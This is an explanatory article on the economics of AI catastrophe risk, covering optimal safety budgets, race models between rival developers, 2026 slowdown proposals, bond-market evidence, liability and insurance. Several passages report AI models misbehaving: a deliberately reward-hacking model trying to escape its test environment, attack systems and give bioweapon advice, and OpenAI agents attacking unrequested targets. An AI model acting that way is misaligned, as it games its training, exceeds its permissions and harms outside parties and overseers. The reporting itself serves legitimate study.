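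Counting all ten years of spending makes safety work ten times as expensive relative to its benefits. Jones's published answers then apply to risks ten times as large:

| Extinction risk over ten years | Published optimum, % of GDP a year | Optimum with all ten years' cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5% | not given | 8.3 |
| 10% | not given | 15.8 |

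With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only once the risk reaches about 2.4%. The risk never exceeds 2% in the simulations, and in roughly five out of six runs the best choice would be to spend nothing.

A large budget is justified if the risk is 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and most of it falls within a decade. If the risk is only 0.38% by 2100, as the superforecasters estimated, safety work would have to be much more effective than Jones assumes to justify a large budget.

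Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,500, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk by 0.085 percentage points. Under Jones's formula it lowers the risk by 0.033 points, so the money would need to be about two and a half times as effective. That is quite possible, because the formula treats the first billion dollars as hardly more useful than the thousandth billion, whereas in a small field the first projects are often the most productive.

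### Why another model says 87.5%

Growiec and Prettner also consider the case where nobody can stop AI development. Their planner would then give up 87.5% of everyone's consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This result assumes log utility, a 3% discount rate and growth of 30% a year once AI has taken over. With higher risk aversion, the planner would give up almost all consumption.

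In this calculation, the planner's payment is certain to eliminate the risk. The payment also does less harm than it seems to, because it doesn't slow growth. If the economy grew by 30% a year, people left with an eighth of their consumption would be back at today's level in about eight years. Here too, Growiec and Prettner value being alive far more highly than Jones does.

Their formula gives a much smaller answer with inputs closer to Jones's. If growth stays at 1.75%, the planner pays 68% of consumption instead of 87.5%. If a year of life is also worth six times annual consumption, the figure falls to 48%, and if the risk is then 1% instead of 10%, it falls to about 6%. That is close to Jones's simple estimate for removing a 1% risk, although Jones's payments stop after 20 years. The two papers' estimates of the value of safety therefore differ less than their headline numbers suggest.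 Neither paper has evidence that spending these amounts would remove the risk.

### What companies spend now

No leading AI company publishes a full safety budget. In September 2026, Anthropic began reporting how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that in a sampled week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and the share was 12% for research that AI carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally.

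The 6% is a share of research computing, so it excludes staff time and the computing power that serves customers. Some safety research needs more human expertise than computing power, as Anthropic pointed out in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In 2026, for example, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic describes safety work as "resource-intensive" in its prospectus but gives no amount, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

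OpenAI has said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The research group Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Even if the monitoring covered all of that computing, it would account for only about $8 billion of the spending. That money would go toward watching existing systems, not research into making future ones safe, so the figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%.

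The business intelligence firm Glass.ai used public profiles and company websites to count the people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The first three companies said the count was too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety work is part of all its key teams, and a search for safety-related roles could easily miss such work.

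Estimates for the whole field are old. Growiec and Prettner cite about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. Both have surely grown since.

One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion, or about 40% of the capital expenditure that the four largest cloud companies expect in 2026. The consultancy McKinsey puts 2026 investment in AI infrastructure and models at about $769 billion, according to The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026). If 6% of that went to safety, safety spending would be $46 billion, or about 0.15% of US GDP. The actual figure is probably far lower, because much of the investment pays for capacity to serve customers.

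In an August 2025 talk, Jones suggested a smaller target of $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of GDP, and called it "straightforward to justify". Spending that much for ten years would pay off if it cut a 1% risk to about 0.97%.

### What a dollar of safety work buys

If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, $1 billion of safety work pays for itself by lowering the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million. Nobody has measured whether any budget would have even that small an effect, and no experiment could detect it. Jones's simulations treat the effect of spending as unknown, letting a whole year's GDP eliminate anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk.

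Researchers can measure how safety work changes a model's behaviour, but there is no accepted way to convert fewer bad actions in a test into a lower probability of extinction. In 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that the model could pass by cheating, of the kind its safety staff try to find and repair. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other computer systems, and it gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This is good evidence that repairing the exercises reduces misbehaviour, though Anthropic says only that it "suspects" its repairs prevented worse incidents.

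Economic models rely on assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) simulates an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. These would be large gains, but they depend on Gan's assumptions about how safety knowledge reduces danger.

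A large budget would also be hard to spend well. A budget of $300 billion would be about $800 million for each of the 373 people Glass.ai found. Most of the money would have to go to computing power and training new researchers, and the returns could fall quickly.

An investor could still use the break-even test on a single project. The hypothetical $100 billion project from earlier, which adds one in 10,000 to the chance of extinction, imposes an expected loss of $340 billion on Americans alone. Its backers could insist on spending $5 billion on safety, which would be worth spending if it removed at least 1.5% of the added risk. Nobody knows how much risk the project adds or what share the spending would remove, but a sceptic would have to argue that one of these numbers is very small.

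Safety work can also speed up AI. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback, which made chatbots more useful and easier to sell. Jones models safety spending as separate from AI development. Lashkari questions whether the two can be separated, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. If $1 billion of safety research makes an AI system reliable enough to release a year earlier, the danger may arrive before researchers have solved other problems. The spending could then reduce the risk less than it does in Jones's model, or even increase it.

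The effect of safety spending therefore depends on where the money comes from. In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety work doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Moving it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better services. An investor who pays for extra safety work without cutting capability research does not cause this delay.

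Investors would also need to know what a company counts as safety. Anthropic could report a safety share above 6% without changing its work if it stopped counting projects split evenly between safety and capabilities as capability research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing by purpose and publish the totals, using a common rule to separate capability research from other research. In the paper's example, capability research uses 66% of a company's computing power normally and 20% under an agreement to slow down.

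Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips and spending the revenue on safety research. To collect $100 billion from the $769 billion of investment in McKinsey's figures, governments would need a tax rate of about 13%, or a higher rate if they taxed only chips. The tax would also make capability research more expensive, which could slow AI development.

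## Why rivals invest when both would gain by waiting

A social planner can make everyone wait for a safer AI, but a company or government can choose only for itself, and if it waits, a rival may go first. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, models this as a preemption race in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In such a race, each side moves early to stop the other from getting ahead. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the math is the same for two companies.

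### Leading or following

Each rival can pay to launch an advanced AI now or leave it to the other. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- V, the prize: what the AI is worth if it works safely
- π, the chance of safe success
- S, the follower's share of the prize
- I, the cost of investing, which only the leader pays
- D, the shared damage: what each rival loses if the AI goes wrong

The expected payoffs are

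Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower has launched nothing but suffers the same expected damage, (1 − π)D, because a catastrophe would hit everyone. A firm moves first if leading pays more than following. Subtracting one payoff from the other removes the damage, and what remains is

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose the investment costs $100 billion, the chance of safe success is 0.9 and the follower gets a fifth of the prize, V. The leader then expects 72% of V and the follower 18%. The difference is 54% of V, so the firm invests once the prize exceeds about $185 billion, regardless of the size of the damage.

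Both firms might still prefer to wait. Tan assumes that the chance of failure shrinks at a steady rate as safety research continues, so if some period of research brings the chance of success to 90%, twice that period brings it to 99%. With a prize of 200 and shared damage of 2,000, the payoffs are:

| | Launch at 90% safety | Launch at 99% safety |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | −156 | +38 |
| Follower | −164 | +20 |

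Leaving aside the cost of delay, both firms do better if the launch happens later. But a firm that expects its rival to launch now will launch first, because it would lose 156 by doing so and 164 by waiting.

Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". The prize is large enough to start the race but too small to cover the leader's own expected losses. The region grows with the damage, because the leader needs a bigger prize to break even while the prize needed to start the race stays the same.

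| Shared damage | Race starts at a prize of | Leader breaks even at | Planner approves at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 185 | 139 | 111 |
| 333 | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| 2,000 | 185 | 417 | 556 |
| 10,000 | 185 | 1,528 | 2,333 |

When damage is large, the planner's threshold is higher than the leader's because the planner counts both rivals' losses. If the rivals are companies, even the planner's threshold is too low, since it leaves out everyone else's losses. Tan concludes that competition always brings the launch too early. That is true when the follower gets nothing, but in this example, the firms wait longer than the planner would if damage is below 333, because each hopes to collect a fifth of the prize without paying for it.

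Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy also holds back, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive it is to strike first. In the AI race, holding back gives no protection, because the rival goes ahead anyway.

### A penalty for the leader alone

A penalty that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out. If the leader loses an additional 500 when the AI goes wrong, the expected penalty is 50, and the race starts at a prize of about 278 (150/0.54) instead of 185. With shared damage of 2,000, there is still a suicide region between 278 and 417. Raising the starting point to the planner's 556 would require the leader to lose an additional 2,000, rather than 500, when the AI goes wrong.

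Tan finds that when the winner takes everything, the penalty has to be twice the shared damage. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the damage from human extinction, so the rule gives a usable figure only for disasters that people would survive. A smaller penalty still delays the launch somewhat.

The leader has to post the money before deployment because nobody could collect it after extinction, or from a company bankrupted by a lesser disaster. Ordinary liability has the same problem. Tan suggests that an independent custodian hold the money, or that the company issue a catastrophe bond, whose proceeds sit in a separate legal entity. The company would forfeit the money if it launched without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong afterwards.

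Tan's equation doesn't match that rule, because it multiplies the penalty by the chance of failure, as if the company paid only after a disaster. If an uncertified launch always costs the full 500, companies start racing to launch without a certificate when the prize reaches about 1,111. The rule is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the equation implies, provided the certifier can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. A company that gets its certificate also gets its money back, and loses only the use of it in the meantime.

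Sharing the prize also works. If the follower's share rises from 20% to 40%, the race starts at 556 without any penalty, and at 50% neither firm gains by going first. Tan points to the "windfall clause", a 2020 proposal under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Investors who pay for a chance at those profits have a reason to resist it.

### Which assumptions matter

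The damage cancels out exactly only if the rival is certain to launch when the firm holds back. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that the rival would then never launch either, in which case both firms get zero. The starting point rises only from 185 to about 215 if the damage is 2,000, but to about 18,000 if the damage is 1 million. When the loss is as large as extinction, even a small chance that the rival will also hold back can outweigh the prize.

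A RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, reaches the opposite conclusion because its two players choose whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the race has already begun, so each side should take its opponent's acceleration as given. Whether that is true depends on the rivals' intentions, which can't be inferred from the mathematics.

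More players make restraint harder. Tan notes that the damage still cancels with more than two, but the bigger problem is that any one of them can launch. If a firm has four rivals and each has an even chance of launching, the chance that at least one does is 94%.

Tan also assumes that a disaster would hurt both rivals equally, but the result doesn't require this. Each firm compares its own payoffs from leading and following, so its loss from a disaster cancels out as long as it is the same in both cases, even if its rival would lose ten times as much. That is true of extinction, but after a smaller accident, the company responsible would face lawsuits and lose customers, while its competitor might not.

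The model is more sensitive to what the firms believe about safety. Suppose a firm gives itself a 90% chance of a safe launch and its rival only 85%. With damage of 2,000, the firm thinks that leading reduces each player's expected loss by 100, which is enough to cover its investment. It will therefore launch for any prize, and greater danger makes it more eager. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". Both rivals can have this motive at once, since each can believe it is the safer one.

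Investors can make the same argument for financing a company that seems more careful than its competitors. They would need evidence that the company is safer than whoever would otherwise lead, and that its success doesn't speed up its competitors. Tan cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei as someone who reasons this way. However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says his strategy is to set standards that competitors then copy, and denies that it means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

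The follower's share is also uncertain. Tan expects it to be close to nothing, on the theory that the first superintelligence would dominate every field. Several companies now sell competing frontier models, which suggests a larger share, but this is weak evidence about a system far more capable than any of those models.

In the model, the leader pays the whole 100 at launch, but a real company spends most of the money earlier, on buildings, chips and training. If it has already spent 90, it counts only the remaining 10 when deciding whether to launch, and the race to launch starts once the prize reaches about 19. Financing early stages such as a data centre therefore makes the final launch harder to resist, even if everyone involved intends to decide about safety later.

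Finally, no government intervenes in the basic model. Tan adds a regulator that imposes the penalty, and also considers letting each rival check the other's progress. Reliable inspections would let a leader slow down while its rival was far behind. Near the end of the race, however, inspections could backfire, because a rival that learned it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system.

### Attempts to slow the race in 2026

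In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs as increasingly agreeing that they might soon need to slow down, but as having too much to lose by doing so alone.

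That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He thought a more capable group with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6–12 months. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

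Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies could start without an exemption from competition law, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

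Evaluators with enough access could give each company some assurance about what the others are doing. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access they promised.

In September, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most powerful models to work on safety and security. It said this had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Tan's model predicts that a limited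 disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow the race unless it changes the payoffs. Two short delays are weak evidence against this prediction, since losing a few weeks does a company little harm while the decisive launch still seems some way off.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to InfoCom, the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. The proposal builds on OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores mean better predictions. On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about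 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68–0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that such a limit could restrict the wrong models. Companies also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks and can make them far more capable without improving this score. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on a capability index that Anthropic uses, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

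| Model | Prediction score (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure, and that limiting it might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. He preferred to combine capability tests, outside auditors, checks on whether models can evade monitoring, and a delay before companies use a new model to build its successor. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. The two companies therefore disagree mostly about what to measure, but an agreement needs a measure that each trusts the other not to cheat on.

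Also on 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for frontier models generally. A law that bound every US company would remove much of the fear that a domestic competitor will go first. Amodei would keep existing liability alongside regulation, but neither his five principles nor OpenAI's two include posting money in advance or sharing profits. If Tan is right that voluntary pauses fail because they don't change the payoffs, much depends on whether such laws pass.

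### Whether restraint would hand the lead to China

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. President Trump opposed a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) agreed with him. Amodei shares part of the worry. He calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible by restricting China's access to chips and stopping its companies from training models on the output of American models.

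One reply is that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have about six months less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. American companies would lose some revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

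These estimates support a moderate slowdown better than a long halt. A 13-month lead might not last through two years without any American progress, and ideas also reach China through leaks, published research and espionage. The restrictions Amodei wants are also hard to enforce. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in South-East Asia and that Beijing can retaliate by withholding rare earths.

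Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why the US would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. These questions are a good objection to treating the lead as a prize in itself. In Tan's model, too, the winner benefits only if the AI is safe.

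The effort to hold China back may also make agreement with it harder. Beijing dismissed Amodei's first essay as a Cold War script, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state-run *China Daily* called the American companies' plan an attempt to "blunt China's AI advance" but also urged the two countries to cooperate on risks neither could manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Chinese regulators have also warned that AI might escape human control.

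*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power used in training and ban research leading towards superintelligence. Because the parties wouldn't trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check what the chips were being used for. According to the November 2025 paper, these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them at once, but advances in AI could undermine them. The acceleration that alarmed Amodei began about seven months later.

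## How far interest rates, liability and insurance reflect the risk

Rival developers that won't agree to slow down might still do so if danger made their projects more expensive. Lenders could charge higher interest, courts could make companies pay for damage, and insurers could raise premiums for careless developers. This wouldn't require agreement on the probability of extinction, because each lender or insurer would act on its own estimate.

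### Why expected extinction should raise interest rates

People save so that they can spend later, so they have less reason to save today if they expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years. If enough people expect either, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to transform the economy or to kill everyone.

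The usual formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person and γ is risk aversion. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, it gives:

| Expected growth | Annual chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 2% |
| 2% | 0% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% |
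| 30% | 0% | 31% |

A 3% interest rate alone doesn't show whether investors expect slightly faster growth or see a 1% chance of extinction every year.

Chow and his co-authors tested whether real interest rates rise with expected growth, using inflation-linked government bonds and professional forecasters' ten-year predictions for up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But expected growth explained only 1% to 27% of the variation in rates, depending on the test.

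Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals to link extinction risk to saving. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and Americans who are pessimistic about their own survival save less. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The prospect of extinction should discourage saving even more, since there would be no heirs.

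The prospect of a disaster that humanity survives can instead push interest rates down, because people buy government bonds to have safe savings to live on afterwards. That may be one reason why the Cold War evidence Chow and his co-authors report on saving and the fear of nuclear war points in both directions. If investors fear both such a disaster and extinction, the two effects could cancel out.

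In their original January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not reflected in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

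Low rates are much better evidence against explosive growth than against extinction. If investors accepted the 5% median risk estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and spread it evenly over 30 years, the risk would be 0.17% a year and would add 0.17 percentage points to the interest rate. Inflation news or a central bank meeting can move rates by that much, so nobody could detect the effect.

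Investors who think the market underestimates the risk of extinction also have little to gain by betting against it. They could borrow heavily and spend the money, but they would face ruin if humanity survived. They could bet on rising interest rates, but they would profit only if other investors came to agree with them early enough for them to enjoy the winnings. A well-informed minority may therefore have hardly any effect on rates.

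### What bond yields did when new AI models came out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for changes in US government bond yields around the release of new AI models. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so the yield falls when the price rises. The first version of the study used 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 version uses 30, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025, and covers models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

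Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They added up the changes in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, and compared the result with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. They repeated the test with 15 days on each side.

The study used the forecasting site Metaculus to judge whether each release suggested faster or slower AI progress. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that brought the date closer. Random dates would produce changes that large only about 0.7% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. For all 30 releases, the figures are 4% and 13%, which is weaker evidence.

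If investors had grown more afraid of extinction as AI advanced, yields should have risen. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average AI release instead lowered investors' forecast of growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of both. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

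Over 30 releases, the fall in the annual chance of an extreme outcome would add up to 2.9 percentage points. A probability can't go below zero, so investors would have had to start in 2022 with an annual chance of at least 2.9%, or about 59% over 30 years. It is hard to believe that buyers of government bonds thought the risk was that high. Andrews and Farboodi describe the model's assumptions as implausible and consider several others.

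Changing fears of extinction can't fully explain how bond prices moved around the releases. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so the chance of survival cancels out of the ratio of their prices, as it does when an investor compares two projects. That ratio changed for long-term bonds around the releases, so investors must have revised some other belief, perhaps about inflation.

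Some economists think yields could fall even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, and people who rely on safe bonds may end up poorer. The safe interest rate falls almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), modelled households racing to build up wealth before AI arrives and found that this would raise one-year rates to 10–16%.

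Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. If investors had become less worried about a US default, the price of insurance against one should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price.

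The most important replication, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), added models that anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the releases of the 24 closed models, rose by about as much around those of the 23 open ones, and hardly changed overall. The two kinds of model use similar technology, so a general belief that AI is advancing faster can't explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Björkegren suggests that investors may care who will profit from the technology, but also that release dates may have coincided with other market news. He found no meaningful difference between releases that made the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that made it later, although Andrews and Farboodi did with their longer series.

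Company spending looks more like a bet on rapid growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026) write in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. This spending is evidence of what executives expect if things go well, but not of how likely they think extinction is.

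### What analysts say

In September 2026, after Anthropic employees had publicly warned that AI might destroy humanity, a reporter asked financial analysts whether the danger mattered to investors. Naveen Sarma of the credit-rating company S&P said "No", according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. He added that whether a company might end civilisation doesn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was much more concerned about ordinary failures, such as that of the security company CrowdStrike, which lost a good part of its market value after releasing a flawed software update.

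Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought talk of AI's dangers could help AI companies, because if AI is that powerful, companies and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where better defenses become worth paying for as attackers become more capable. An AI company's expected income could then rise with the harm that AI does to other people.

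The investor Paul Kedrosky, however, told Axios that opinions were "all over the map", and that some investors feared the warnings would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their shares. Even these investors were worried about their holdings rather than about extinction.

Share prices would be hard to interpret even if analysts did care about extinction risk. Extinction would make shares worthless, while safe transformative AI might greatly increase profits. But faster growth would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, and Chow and colleagues point out that share prices could fall overall. The profits might also go to private companies, or a government might seize them. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 index and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia mostly moved no more around AI releases than on random dates.

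### How little of the damage a company expects to pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that companies that deploy AI systems nobody has properly checked keep the gains and pass the risks on to everyone else. They call for liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare, severe failures, although a court cannot collect more than a company has.

Suppose a company has $100 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $1 billion, because a disaster can take only its $100 billion. The company is judgment-proof for the other 98% of the harm. This weakens its reasons to take care:

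| Safety measure | Reduction in expected harm | Reduction in the company's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of disaster | $25 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Remove the chance of disaster | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Limit the damage to $500 billion | $45 billion | Nothing |

A company that cared only about money would not spend $2 billion on any of these measures. It would spend nothing to reduce the damage from $5 trillion to $500 billion, since either amount would bankrupt it.

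Borrowing reduces how much victims can collect from the company. If lenders have first claim on $60 billion of its buildings and chips, victims can collect at most the remaining $40 billion. Higher interest on the loans does little to help, because lenders charge for their own possible losses, not the victims'.

Liability law relies on companies taking care to avoid losses, and evidence from other industries suggests that they take less care when bankruptcy limits what they can lose. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage, including one of oil drilling, that found strong signs of this effect. Making insurance compulsory reduced the problem. Trout also mentions that the possibility of bankruptcy can encourage safety spending, because victims could otherwise claim that money after a disaster. But with a 1% chance of disaster, this lowers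 the real cost of a dollar of safety spending only to 99 cents.

Companies also have reasons to be careful that don't appear in their accounts, such as future profits and the wishes of the people who run them. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to pay for an accident. If he is right, limited assets are not the main reason for any recklessness at these companies, and giving them more assets or more liability wouldn't prevent it.

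### When insurance makes an industry safer

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. But insurers also want to avoid paying claims, so they may charge risky customers more, inspect their premises or refuse to cover them. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to benefit from wider use of AI insurance but did not fund the research.

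The largest liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, each cover a few billion dollars. Some companies hold several, but Trout thinks none has total cover above $20 billion. He therefore asks which AI companies could pay a sudden $20 billion bill themselves. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. In 2025, Trout thought that many smaller AI companies could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might manage only if investors gave them more money. Anthropic's prospects of raising that much have improved since.

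Because the richest companies pass this test, Trout concludes that a shortage of assets is not the industry's main problem. This conclusion follows only for damage that insurers could cover. If AI caused $5 trillion in damage, no AI company could pay for it in full, even those with hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion for all the risks they cover, which is less than a quarter of the damage.

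In the earlier example, $20 billion of insurance would raise the expected compensation from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, out of $50 billion of expected harm. If the 1% chance is annual, a fair premium would be $200 million a year. Halving the danger would cut the company's premium by $100 million a year, a weak incentive compared with the $25 billion benefit to everyone else. The case for insurance therefore depends more on what insurers require of companies than on the premiums they charge.

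Insurers have made some industries safer. Car insurers paid for an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in a crash, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Nuclear insurers inspect power plants. Trout expects insurance to improve safety most when a few large companies buy cover for rare accidents that would hurt outsiders. Because a single accident could cost so much, the insurer can't rely on learning from a long series of claims. A single specialised insurer would also gain more from safety research, because it would have no competitors to copy the results.

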